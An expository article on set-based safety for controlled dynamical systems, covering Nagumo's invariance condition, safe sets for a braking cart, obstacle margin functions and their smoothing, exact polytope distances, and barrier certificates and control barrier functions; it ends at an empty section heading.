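# Set-based safety specifications for learned controllers and dynamical systems

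## Background: what it means for a system to stay in a set

A set-based safety specification divides the possible states of a system that changes over time, such as a car, a robot arm or an aircraft, into allowed and forbidden ones, and requires that the system never enter a forbidden state. Examples include "Do not touch the wall" and a minimum distance between two aircraft. The mathematics comes from the theory of differential equations and from control engineering. Much of the current interest comes from robotics, where engineers increasingly use machine learning to produce controllers and then need a way to know that these controllers will obey the specification.

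### Systems, inputs and learned controllers

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a cart on a straight track two numbers are enough, the position p and the velocity v. The input u collects the quantities that a controller can set directly, such as the cart's acceleration. Motors and brakes have limits, so u has to come from a bounded set of permitted inputs. Most of the theory assumes that the state changes according to the control-affine model

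dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x), the drift, is the rate at which the state changes when the input is zero, and g(x) converts the input into a rate of change of the state. "Affine" means that in any fixed state dx/dt is a constant plus a term linear in u, even if f and g are complicated functions of x. The cart obeys dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, so f = (v, 0) and g = (0, 1). Control engineers call this system the double integrator.

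A controller is a rule π that sets the input u based on the state x, so u = π(x). Substituting this into the model dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u gives the closed-loop system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)π(x), an ordinary differential equation with no free input. If f, g and π are locally Lipschitz (near any state, the change in their values is at most some constant times the change in x), exactly one trajectory starts from each state.

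A learned controller gets its rule π from training on data. Reinforcement learning adjusts π over many trials to collect more of a numerical reward, and imitation learning fits π to an expert's demonstrations. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, treat a robot arm that runs an imitation-learned policy as a control-affine system like the one above, so the same mathematics applies to it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that optimising a reward empirically gives no formal assurance about the resulting controller. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, observes that without a separate safety mechanism, a learned policy's safety depends on how well it generalises from the training scenarios to the environment where it is deployed.

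### Why testing alone does not settle the matter

One way to test a controller is to run it many times and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still gives this result a 5% chance is roughly 3/n. At 95% confidence, twenty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and fifty with a rate as high as 5.8%. According to Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, robotics demonstrations often rest on ten to a hundred trials.

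Safety-critical industries work with far smaller failure probabilities. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹ (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). Certifying that rate by sampling takes about three billion runs without a failure (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, 2026). For road vehicles, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability would take millions and possibly billions of miles of driving. According to the trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million failure-free miles, which also follows from the 3/n rule.

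Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but they can still miss rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand, and found that it then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 random episodes would have had about a 90% chance of showing no falls. They also trained a predictor of which starting poses lead to falls, and a search guided by it needed a median of 33 episodes to find one. Even a guided search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

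The 3/n bound holds only for the conditions from which the tester drew the trials, and *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation-based testing depend strongly on how well those conditions cover real operation. A claim that a system stays in a set concerns every starting state in the set and all later time. A finite number of finite runs covers neither, so a proof has to come from the system's dynamics. Kim points out that without such a proof, a system that has succeeded a million times can fail on the next run.

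### Failure set, allowed set, safe set

The failure set F contains the states that already violate the specification, and the allowed set A contains all other states. The sign of a margin function c separates the two sets, with c(x) < 0 on F and c(x) ≥ 0 on A. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. The state consists of eight numbers, the horizontal position and velocity of both aircraft, and c is the distance between the aircraft in metres, minus 30.

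Nothing in that function refers to speed. A wingman at 31 metres satisfies the specification even if he is closing so fast that no manoeuvre can now keep him outside the limit. To exclude such states one needs a notion that looks at the future as well as the present, and forward invariance is that notion. A set S is forward invariant if

x(0) in S implies x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0.

Forward invariance is a property of the closed loop, so it is defined only once the controller is fixed. Before then, one can ask whether a suitable controller exists. A safe set, or controlled invariant set, is a subset of A such that, from every state in the subset, some permitted choice of inputs keeps the system in the subset forever.

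The union of two safe sets is again safe, because each state in it can use the inputs that already worked in the set it came from. It follows that there is a largest safe set S*, which contains all the others:

S ⊆ S* ⊆ A.

Mathematicians call S* the viability kernel of A. States in A but outside S* satisfy the specification now but will violate it whatever the controller does. Roboticists call these inevitable collision states. Some authors use "safe" for any state that is not yet a failure, so the word can mean membership in A or in S*, depending on the paper.

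In some models, the whole allowed set is safe. For example, if a robot's input is its velocity and the model has no inertia, then u = 0 stops the robot immediately. Kim complains that some published demonstrations of safe controllers use only such models, where even a naive distance constraint would prevent collisions.

### Nagumo's condition

Checking forward invariance directly from the definition would require following every trajectory forever. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo found a condition that involves only the boundary of the set. At every boundary point, the motion must point inward or along the boundary. Checking the boundary is enough because trajectories are continuous, so they cannot leave a closed set without passing through a boundary point.

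In symbols, write the set as S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} for a differentiable function h whose gradient ∇h is nonzero on the boundary. The condition is

∇h(x) · dx/dt ≥ 0 whenever h(x) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, so the inequality forbids h to be falling at the moment it reaches zero. With an input still to choose, the requirement becomes that at each boundary point some permitted u satisfies ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0, and that these choices fit together into a controller with well-defined trajectories. (Control barrier functions extend the inequality to the interior of the set, where they limit how fast h may fall.)

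A more general version of the theorem does not use h. The tangent cone of S at a point x contains the directions w for which the distance from x + tw to S, divided by t, comes arbitrarily close to zero as t shrinks to zero. Inside the set, the cone contains every direction. At a boundary point, it contains only those that lead inward or along the edge. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states that, for locally Lipschitz dynamics, a closed set is forward invariant if and only if dx/dt lies in the tangent cone at every boundary point. This version applies to sets with corners, and the tangent cone depends only on the shape of the set.

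The gradient form also depends on the choice of h, and it requires a nonzero gradient on the boundary because otherwise the test can pass a system that leaves the set. For example, a system with dx/dt = −1 leaves the half-line x ≥ 0 as soon as it reaches zero. With h(x) = x, the left side of the inequality is −1 at the boundary, so the test correctly fails. The function h(x) = x³ describes the same half-line, but its gradient at zero is zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and the test wrongly passes.

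The proviso about unique trajectories also matters. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version of Nagumo's 1942 paper. The paper's first theorem is weaker than the one textbooks now attach to his name. It assumes only continuous dynamics and guarantees that from each point of the set at least one solution remains in the set for some time, though others may leave. For example, the equation dx/dt = −√|x| has zero velocity at x = 0, so the half-line x ≥ 0 meets the condition. The solution x(t) = 0 stays in the half-line, but x(t) = −t²/4 starts at the same point, solves the same equation and leaves immediately. A later theorem in the paper excludes such cases with a Lipschitz-type bound on how much the velocity just outside the set may differ from the velocity at the nearest point inside. Modern statements, such as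 the one in *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020), usually assume unique solutions. This assumption can fail in practice, because a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every instant may jump from one input to another as the state changes.

### The cart and the wall

A wall stands at p = 0, the cart is on the side where p is positive, and its acceleration u satisfies |u| ≤ u_max. The cart is approaching the wall when its velocity v is negative. The specification is p ≥ 0, so the margin function is c(p, v) = p.

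The allowed set fails Nagumo's condition. With h = p, the rate of change of h is v, which does not directly depend on the input, so no permitted acceleration makes that rate nonnegative at the wall when v < 0. Kim illustrates this with a cart that starts at the wall and moves towards it at the speed of light, but the condition fails for any approach speed.

To find the largest safe set, suppose the cart is at p with v < 0 and brakes as hard as it can, u = u_max. Its velocity after time t is v + u_max t, which reaches zero at t = −v/u_max. Its position in the meantime is p + vt + ½u_max t². Substituting the stopping time gives a final position of

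p − v²/(2u_max),

so the stopping distance is v²/(2u_max). If the final position is nonnegative, the cart comes to rest before the wall, or just at it, and u = 0 keeps it there. If the final position is negative, nothing helps. Any other permitted input leaves the velocity at each moment no higher than full braking would, and hence leaves the cart no further from the wall. When v ≥ 0 the cart is standing still or moving away, and u = 0 is enough. The largest safe set is therefore

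S* = {p ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0} ∪ {p ≥ v²/(2u_max) and v < 0}.

Derajić and Kim give the same result, as do Hobbs and colleagues with the direction of the position axis reversed.

Nagumo's condition confirms this and also shows which input the controller needs on the curved part of the boundary. Let h = p − v²/(2u_max), whose rate of change is v(1 − u/u_max). Since v is negative there, this rate is nonnegative only for u = u_max, where it equals zero and the cart slides along the boundary until it stops. Any smaller input takes the cart out of the set.

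Suppose u_max = 1, p = 4 and v = −4. The margin is 4, which is positive, so the state is allowed. But stopping takes 16/2 = 8 units of distance, twice what is available. Even under full braking, the cart hits the wall after about 1.17 units of time, at a speed of about 2.83. If it had been coasting at speed 4, the last moment to brake was one time unit earlier, at p = 8. The action that caused a violation may therefore lie many steps back, which is why Kresse and colleagues consider it insufficient to suppress only the actions that lead directly to an unsafe next state.

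With brakes twice as strong, u_max = 2, the stopping distance from the same state is exactly 4, so the state is now in the safe set. A controller that never uses more than half of its braking power can guarantee safety during an approach only from the smaller set p ≥ v²/u_max, which requires a distance of 16 when v = −4 and u_max = 1. The braking limit and the controller's behavior both affect which states can be guaranteed safe, but the specification remains p ≥ 0.

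The specification therefore differs from the set in which a controller can actually keep the system, and the rest of the subject is about finding that set from the specification. For the cart, a few lines of algebra were enough. In general no such formula exists, and Kresse and colleagues note that computing the unrecoverable states exactly can be intractable, and is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. So engineers approximate the largest safe set numerically, or look for a smaller one that they can prove safe.

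## Writing an unsafe region as a function

For the cart, the position served as the margin function. Shapes in the plane leave more choice, because many functions can have the same sign at every point but different values and gradients. The second recurring example is a point robot at position x = (x₁, x₂) whose input u is its velocity, so dx/dt = u. The robot must stay out of a disc with centre q = (0, 4) and radius 2.

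### Sign conventions

Any function h defines a superlevel set, where h(x) ≥ 0, and a sublevel set, where h(x) ≤ 0. The superlevel set of a margin function is the allowed set. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) uses this convention, as do most papers on control barrier functions. Papers on barrier certificates often use the opposite convention, in which the function is positive on the unsafe region. Multiplying the function by −1 converts one convention into the other, but it also reverses every inequality on the rate of change, so a function that must not fall too fast becomes one that must not rise too fast.

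The sign also depends on whether the shape is an obstacle or a region the system must stay in. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses R² − |x − q|² to keep robots inside a circle of radius R, so the function is positive inside. Both signs can occur in one paper. *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) defines the safe region by c(x) ≥ 0, but in its example with two rectangular obstacles, c is positive inside the obstacles and must be negated before it can be used as a constraint. The easiest check is to evaluate the function at a state that is obviously safe or unsafe, such as the centre of the disc obstacle, where the value must be negative.

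### Two functions for one disc

Two common margin functions for the disc are the squared form and the signed distance:

c₁(x) = |x − q|² − 4

c₂(x) = |x − q| − 2

Both functions are negative inside the disc, zero on the circle and positive outside, so they define the same allowed set, but their values and gradients differ almost everywhere.

| Position | Squared form c₁ | Gradient of c₁ | Signed distance c₂ | Gradient of c₂ |
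|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 14) | 96 | (0, 20) | 8 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 7) | 5 | (0, 6) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 6), on the circle | 0 | (0, 4) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 4), the centre | −4 | (0, 0) | −2 | does not exist |

At (0, 7) the robot is one unit from the disc. If it drives straight at the disc at speed 1, c₁ falls at rate 6 and c₂ at rate 1. Because the same motion changes the two functions at different rates, the choice of function affects a safety filter's corrections.

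The two functions are related by c₁ = c₂² + 4c₂. The expression s² + 4s is zero at s = 0 and increases for all s above −2, the lowest value c₂ can take, so c₁ and c₂ always have the same sign. Molnar and Ames state more generally that applying any continuous, strictly increasing function that is zero at zero leaves the set unchanged. They suggest using such functions to put margins of very different sizes on one scale, for example with the hyperbolic tangent, which maps every value into the interval from −1 to 1.

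The same threshold gives different clearances in the two forms. Requiring c₂ ≥ 0.5 keeps the robot at least half a unit from the disc, but c₁ ≥ 0.5 only keeps it at least √4.5 − 2 ≈ 0.12 away. In *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions*, Lutkus, Chong and Lindemann (2025) use squared distances between points because these are differentiable everywhere. Their safety margin of 0.05 is in squared units, so it corresponds to a clearance of √0.05, or about 0.22.

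### Why the gradient must not vanish on the boundary

The function (|x − q| − 2)³ describes the disc but has the same defect as x³ had for the half-line. Its gradient is zero on the whole circle, so Nagumo's test gives the same result for motion into the disc as for motion away from it.

A nonzero gradient also guarantees that the function changes sign across the boundary, and that the boundary is locally a smooth curve or surface. The function (|x − q|² − 4)² is zero exactly on the circle, but its gradient is also zero there. The function is positive on both sides, so its superlevel set is the entire plane and does not exclude the obstacle. A zero gradient matters less away from the boundary. The gradient of c₁ is zero at the disc's centre, but this affects only a robot that starts there and has to find its way out.

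A nonzero gradient isn't always enough. The cart's margin function p has gradient (1, 0) everywhere, yet its rate of change, v, doesn't contain the input. The controller needs a gradient with a component that the input can influence, which in the control-affine model means ∇h(x) · g(x) ≠ 0. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation among Polytopic Sets*, assume this wherever h = 0. For the cart, the stopping-distance function p − v²/(2u_max) has such a component, −v/u_max, except when the cart is at rest.

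### Signed distance and its kinks

For a general obstacle, the signed distance at x is the distance from x to the obstacle's boundary, taken as positive outside the obstacle and negative inside. It measures clearance in units of length. Where the gradient exists, it has length 1, because moving one unit directly away from the nearest boundary point adds one unit of distance.

The gradient of the signed distance does not exist where several boundary points are equally near. At the centre of a disc, every boundary point is equally near. In a square, the ties lie along the two diagonals, and the corners also belong to this set, which is called the skeleton or medial axis. Outside a convex obstacle the nearest point is unique, so the signed distance is smooth there, even around a corner. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski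 Operations for Safe Navigation among Polytopes* that rounding off an obstacle's corners cannot remove the kinks in the signed distance inside it. For example, a disc has no corners, but its signed distance still has a kink at the centre.

Several obstacles together produce kinks in the allowed set too. If we add a second disc of radius 2 with centre (0, −4), every point on the horizontal axis is equally far from both discs. When the robot crosses the origin from above, the distance to the nearest disc stays continuous, but its gradient flips from (0, −1) to (0, 1).

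### Combining constraints with min and max

Most specifications contain more than one constraint. If each is written as hᵢ(x) ≥ 0, all of them hold exactly when the smallest hᵢ(x) is nonnegative, and at least one holds exactly when the largest is. So "and" becomes a minimum, "or" becomes a maximum, and "not" becomes a change of sign, except that points where hᵢ(x) = 0 then satisfy both a constraint and its negation. If the constraints are written as hᵢ(x) ≤ 0 instead, the minimum and maximum swap.

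A rectangle shows how this works. Take the square that just contains the disc, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between 2 and 6. Four half-planes describe it:

a₁ = x₁ + 2, a₂ = 2 − x₁, a₃ = x₂ − 2, a₄ = 6 − x₂.

A robot that must stay inside the square has to satisfy all four constraints, so its margin function is min(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄). If the square is an obstacle, the robot must be left of, right of, below, or above it, so the margin function is max(−a₁, −a₂, −a₃, −a₄), the negative of the first. At (0, 7) the four terms are −2, −2, −5 and 1, so the margin is 1.

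That happens to equal the signed distance. The two functions again describe the same set, but their values differ near the corners. At (5, 10) the maximum is 4, while the nearest point of the square is the corner (2, 6), at a distance of 5.

Molnar and Ames nest these operations. A robot avoiding three rectangular obstacles must stay outside all three (an "and"), and it is outside a rectangle when it is beyond at least one of the four sides (an "or"). The margin function is therefore a minimum of three maxima, each over four half-planes. A robot that must stay on a road network needs the reverse order. It must be between the two edges of at least one road, so its margin function is a maximum of minima.

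Some requirements ask for a number of constraints without fixing which ones. Manda and colleagues write "at least two of three" as

max(min(h₁, h₂), min(h₂, h₃), min(h₁, h₃)).

If the three values are 3, −1 and 0.5, the result is 0.5, the second largest. Ong and colleagues use the general rule that at least r of p constraints hold exactly when the r-th largest value is nonnegative. Setting r = p gives the minimum, and r = 1 gives the maximum. For the square's four half-planes, requiring all four constraints gives the square itself, while requiring at least three gives a cross, because a point may then lie beyond any one side but not beyond two.

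Sorting takes much less computation than listing the combinations. In a simulation by Ong and colleagues, eleven robots patrol two L-shaped regions, and each region must always contain at least four of them. Six half-planes describe each L, so their controller handles 11 × 2 × 6 = 132 inequalities. They put the number of Boolean combinations at 5,448. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because any group of five or more robots contains a group of four, so listing the 330 groups of four for each region would be enough. That is still a large number, 660 groups in total, and it grows quickly with the size of the team.

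### Smoothing the corners

Minimum, maximum and sorting all have kinks where two values tie. Ong and colleagues keep the kinks, and with them the exact set, by imposing conditions on the individual constraints. Others replace min and max by smooth approximations so that the result has a gradient everywhere. (Proving invariance at a corner without smoothing takes the tangent-cone version of Nagumo's theorem or a generalised gradient.) The usual choice is the log-sum-exp function:

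smooth max = (1/κ) ln(exp(κh₁) + … + exp(κh_N))

smooth min = −(1/κ) ln(exp(−κh₁) + … + exp(−κh_N))

The positive number κ sets the sharpness. The error bound follows from one observation. A sum of N positive terms is at least its largest term and at most N times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by κ gives

max hᵢ ≤ smooth max ≤ max hᵢ + ln(N)/κ

min hᵢ − ln(N)/κ ≤ smooth min ≤ min hᵢ.

For N = 4 and κ = 10, the error is at most 0.139.

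Since positive values mean a state is allowed, an approximation that is too high can admit unsafe states, while one that is too low can only exclude safe ones. The smooth min never exceeds the true minimum, so all the constraints hold wherever it is nonnegative. For a robot confined to the square, the smooth min only trims the corners, where its value is −ln(2)/10 ≈ −0.069.

The smooth max has the opposite error. If the square is an obstacle and the robot is at (1.95, 5.95), just inside a corner, the true margin is −0.05. Two of the four terms tie at that value and the other two are negligible, so the smooth max is −0.05 + 0.069 ≈ 0.019, and a forbidden state counts as allowed. Subtracting ln(N)/κ from the smooth max prevents this everywhere, because the result cannot exceed the true maximum. However, the robot can no longer use a strip about 0.139 wide along each flat side of the square,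 although the unshifted function was almost exact there.

Only two sides meet at any corner of a rectangle, so Molnar and Ames subtract ln(2)/κ instead of ln(4)/κ. The resulting boundary passes very close to the corners. With κ = 2, as in their first simulation, this reduces the shift from 0.69 to 0.35.

For nested formulas, the errors from each level add up. With three rectangles and κ = 10, the unshifted function may lie up to ln(4)/10 ≈ 0.139 above the exact one, because of the maxima over four sides, and up to ln(3)/10 ≈ 0.110 below it, because of the minimum over three obstacles. A larger κ tightens both bounds, but it also makes the gradient turn more abruptly near a tie, and very large exponents cause numerical problems. κ multiplies the margins, so its effect depends on their units, and the same κ gives a different shape for squared forms than for distances.

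Smoothing can also bring back the vanishing-gradient problem. The gradient of the smooth min is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with equal weights where the values tie. Halfway between two facing obstacles, the two gradients are opposite and cancel. If κ = 10 and the gap is 0.139 wide, each distance at the midpoint is 0.069, and the smooth min and its gradient are both zero there. The midpoint then lies on the boundary of the smoothed set, but the boundary condition gives no information there. In any narrower gap, the smooth min is negative at the midpoint, so the passage is closed.

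### What an enclosing ball or ellipsoid costs

Another way to avoid corners is to enclose the polygon, or in higher dimensions the polytope, in a ball or an ellipsoid. Such shapes have simple differentiable formulas, and enclosing an obstacle errs on the safe side because it only enlarges the forbidden region. (A region that the robot must stay inside needs an inscribed shape instead.)

The loss can be large for long objects. Consider a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide. The smallest circle around it has a radius of √5 ≈ 2.24 metres and extends 1.24 metres beyond each long side. It covers almost twice the car's area. Two such cars side by side would touch when their centres are 2 metres apart, but their circles already overlap at 4.47 metres. The ellipse of smallest area does better, with

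c(x) = x₁²/8 + x₂²/2 − 1

when the car's centre is at the origin and its length lies along x₁. It extends 0.41 metres beyond the long sides and 0.83 metres beyond the ends, so parallel cars need 2.83 metres between centres. This function isn't a distance either. Its gradient has length 0.71 at the tips of the ellipse and 1.41 at the sides, so the same small value of c stands for about twice as much clearance at the tips.

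Enclosing a nonconvex shape may make the task impossible. Lutkus and colleagues show this with a C-shaped robot that must move so that a rectangular obstacle ends up in its opening. If a sphere encloses the robot, the robot stops before reaching the target because the sphere fills the opening. Covering the shapes with many small balls would preserve the opening, but each ball adds constraints.

In their own method, Lutkus and colleagues cover both shapes with sample points and take the smallest distance between a sample on the robot and one on the obstacle. If every point of each shape lies within ρ of a sample, this overestimates the true distance by at most 2ρ, so subtracting 2ρ is safe. But they state their bound for squared distances, where it fails because the triangle inequality doesn't hold. Suppose two shapes are 10 units apart and the nearest samples lie 0.1 further back on each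 side. The squared distance is then 104.04 instead of 100, an error of 4.04, but their lemma allows for only 0.02. The method still works with a corrected margin.

### The exact distance between polytopes

The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues keeps the polytopes as they are. Their method is based on a classical construction called the Minkowski difference, which is the set of all differences o − r, where o is a point of the obstacle and r is a point of the robot. The robot and the obstacle share a point exactly when this set contains the origin. So the signed distance between the two shapes equals the signed distance from the origin to this set. In the plane, the difference of two convex polygons is a convex polygon with at most as many edges as the two have together.

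Let the obstacle be the square from before, and let the robot be a square of side 2 centred at (0, 8). The Minkowski difference is the rectangle with horizontal coordinates from −3 to 3 and vertical coordinates from −7 to −1. Its nearest point to the origin is (0, −1), so the distance is 1, the gap between the robot's lower edge at height 7 and the obstacle's upper edge at height 6. If the robot moves down to (0, 6.5), the rectangle's vertical range becomes −5.5 to 0.5. The origin then lies inside the rectangle, 0.5 from the nearest side, so the signed distance is −0.5.

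In general, the difference is the set of points z with aᵢ · z ≤ bᵢ for each side i. When the shapes are apart, the distance between them is the smallest |z| in this set, which a quadratic program finds by minimising |z|². When they overlap, that program returns zero however deep the overlap is, so Chen and colleagues instead solve a linear program for the largest s with |aᵢ|s ≤ bᵢ for every i. This s is the smallest of the ratios bᵢ/|aᵢ|, which is the distance from the origin to the nearest side. The signed distance is −s.

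They also derive exact formulas for the gradient. The gradient with respect to position has length 1, and the gradient with respect to the robot's orientation depends on where on the robot the nearest point lies. The orientation formula holds only in two dimensions, because in three dimensions the Minkowski difference can have faces that come from neither shape. Rotation also adds kinks where an edge of the robot becomes parallel to an edge of the obstacle. The distance can be at a local maximum with respect to turning there, so a controller that turns to gain clearance may settle at that orientation. In a test of three robot shapes, one ended up facing the obstacle and stalled. An earlier, approximate gradient had hidden this effect.

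Chen and colleagues compared their exact method with two others in simulation. It took a tighter path around an obstacle than a log-sum-exp method that Molnar published in 2025. The log-sum-exp method needed only about half the computing time, but its robot clipped the obstacle slightly when the shift was too small. The exact method also reached the goal sooner than a method by Thirugnanam and colleagues that uses a lower bound on the rate of change of the distance, and with a six-sided obstacle it was less prone to situations in which no input satisfies the constraints. These individual scenarios illustrate the trade-off but do not measure how large it usually is.

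Computing time matters because the controller has to solve the programs at every control step. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported an average of 7.38 milliseconds per step with one obstacle and 19.63 milliseconds with four. A controller that runs 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds per step, so it could not have handled four obstacles in real time on the desktop computer they used.

### One polynomial for the whole scene

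Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance via Bernstein Polynomial Approximations*, do most of the geometric work in advance. They compute the signed distance at many sample points and fit a smooth function to these values by least squares. (A similar fit is possible when labelled examples, rather than known shapes, define the unsafe region.) The building blocks are Bernstein polynomials. For a coordinate ξ scaled to run from 0 to 1, the polynomials of order Q are

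C(Q−1, k) ξᵏ(1 − ξ)^(Q−1−k), for k = 0, …, Q − 1,

where C(Q−1, k) is the binomial coefficient. In the plane, the method multiplies each polynomial in one coordinate by each in the other, which gives Q² terms.

A single function can represent all obstacles at once, so the controller needs only one constraint. The exact distance to several obstacles has kinks where the nearest obstacle changes, as between the two discs, but a polynomial is smooth everywhere. To represent all obstacles with one polynomial, Jo and colleagues replace the robot with a circle and enlarge the obstacles by its radius. Treating the robot as a circle loses part of the precision gained in describing the obstacles. When this approach is too cautious, they suggest using a separate constraint for each obstacle.

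In their first experiment, they fitted five obstacles with a function of order 23, which has 529 coefficients. The function's zero level did not fully enclose the true shapes, so they used the 0.27 level instead. The margin function is therefore the fitted distance minus 0.27, where a positive value means allowed. For scale, the straight line from start to goal was about 8.6 units long.

Jo and colleagues then ran five random trials for each of thirteen obstacle counts, from 1 to 24. The true distance between the robot and the obstacles stayed positive in all 65 trials, and the computing time per step grew slowly with the number of obstacles. Treated as one sample, 65 trials without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.5% at 95% confidence. They did not run a competing method on the same scenes, so the results don't show how the approach compares with exact distances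 in speed or caution.

A guarantee for the real obstacles also depends on how well the function fits them. Jo and colleagues assume that the gradient of the fitted function is nonzero on the boundary. The chosen level must cover the largest error anywhere along the obstacles' edges, but least squares minimises only the sum of squared errors at the sample points. A fit can therefore have a small average error and still place a corner of an obstacle in the allowed region.

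## Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

Nagumo's condition tests whether a given set is forward invariant. Proving a system safe also requires that the set contain every starting state and no failure state. A barrier certificate is a function that defines a set meeting all these requirements. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, used such functions for systems without a free input, such as a cart with a fixed controller. Control barrier functions (CBFs) extend the idea to systems whose input has not yet been chosen.

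### Three conditions and a short proof

Suppose the system obeys dx/dt = f(x, d), where the disturbance d can take any value in a known set. It starts somewhere in a set X₀ and must never reach the failure set F. Prajna and Jadbabaie make their function positive on F. With the sign reversed, so that positive means allowed, a barrier certificate is a differentiable function h that satisfies

h(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X₀,

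h(x) < 0 for every x in F,

∇h(x) · f(x, d) ≥ 0 for every d, whenever h(x) = 0.

Every trajectory starts with h ≥ 0. For a trajectory to reach F, h would have to become negative. Because h changes continuously, it would first have to pass through zero, where the third condition keeps it from falling. So no trajectory reaches F, and the proof doesn't require solving the differential equation.

Suppose the cart has the controller u = −v, which brakes in proportion to speed, with u_max = 2. It starts at p ≥ 2 with a velocity between −2 and 0. The velocity decays towards zero without changing sign, so only states with v ≤ 0 matter. The function h = p + v is a certificate. It is nonnegative at every starting state and negative wherever p < 0 and v ≤ 0. Its rate of change is v − v = 0, so h keeps its starting value, which is the position the cart approaches as it slows.

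The proof has a gap, though, because a rate of zero at one instant doesn't stop h from falling immediately afterwards, as we saw with x³ on the half-line. A nonzero gradient on the boundary, together with unique trajectories, closes the gap here too. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses a strict inequality in the third condition, which also closes the gap because h cannot go from zero to a negative value if it is rising whenever it equals zero.

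Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a more restrictive version, in which the third condition must hold in every state, not only where h = 0. Then h never falls along any trajectory, so safety follows directly. In this version each condition is linear in h, so the average of two certificates is again a certificate, which makes the search much easier. But the restriction is severe. Suppose a robot drives from 8 units away from the disc to 1 unit away and then turns off. The robot is never in danger, but its signed distance to the disc falls, so the signed distance cannot serve as the certificate.

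For hybrid systems, Prajna and Jadbabaie use one function per discrete mode and also require that a switch between modes never changes the function value from nonnegative to negative.

### The CBF inequality

Early definitions of a CBF kept the same restriction and asked for an input that stops h from falling anywhere in the set. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, point out, this makes every smaller set {h ≥ c} invariant too, which is far more than safety requires. The definition now in general use lets h fall, but more slowly near the boundary. A differentiable function h is a CBF if some class-K function α satisfies

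sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

for every x in a domain D that contains the set S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

U is the set of permitted inputs. The Lie derivative L_f h = ∇h · f is the rate at which h changes when the input is zero, and the Lie derivative L_g h = ∇h · g is the amount by which each unit of input changes that rate. The bracket is therefore dh/dt, and the supremum is the largest dh/dt that any permitted input can achieve. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, and is extended to accept negative arguments. On the boundary, h = 0 and so α(h) = 0, which gives Nagumo's condition. Inside the set, h may fall at a rate of at most α(h), and outside it h must rise.

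To see why this makes S invariant, suppose a controller picks an input that satisfies the inequality at every moment, and let α(s) = as with a > 0. Then dh/dt ≥ −ah along the trajectory. The derivative of exp(at)h is exp(at)(dh/dt + ah), which is nonnegative, so exp(at)h never falls. Hence

h(x(t)) ≥ exp(−at) h(x(0)) ≥ 0.

For other choices of α, Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) prove in *Characterizing Safety* that h never drops below the lowest solution w of dw/dt = −α(w) that starts at the same value as h. If α is locally Lipschitz, each starting value has only one solution. The constant w = 0 is a solution, so a solution that starts above zero cannot cross it.

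Without the Lipschitz condition, satisfying the inequality only on S does not guarantee invariance. Konda and colleagues return to h = x³ and dx/dt = −1, and take α(s) = 3s^(2/3) for s ≥ 0, with the mirror image for negative s. The inequality holds at every x ≥ 0, but the system still leaves S. For x < 0 the inequality fails, because it requires h to rise and h continues to fall. If the inequality holds on both sides of the boundary, S is invariant even where the gradient vanishes, because leaving S would require h to fall through negative values at which the inequality makes it rise.

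Ames and colleagues value the condition outside S because it makes the controller drive the system back into S if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. Invariance does not require this. For dx/dt = x, the half-line x ≥ 0 is invariant, but every trajectory that starts at a negative x moves further away from it, so h = x meets the condition on S and fails it outside.

The theorem in Ames and colleagues also assumes that the controller is Lipschitz. A CBF guarantees a suitable input in each state, but these inputs need not fit together continuously, and Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, discuss cases in which no continuous choice exists. de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, prove that a control-affine system with unlimited inputs has a smooth safe controller if the inequality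 is strict throughout S. (They also show that the shape of a set can rule out a CBF altogether.)

### When the choice of function matters

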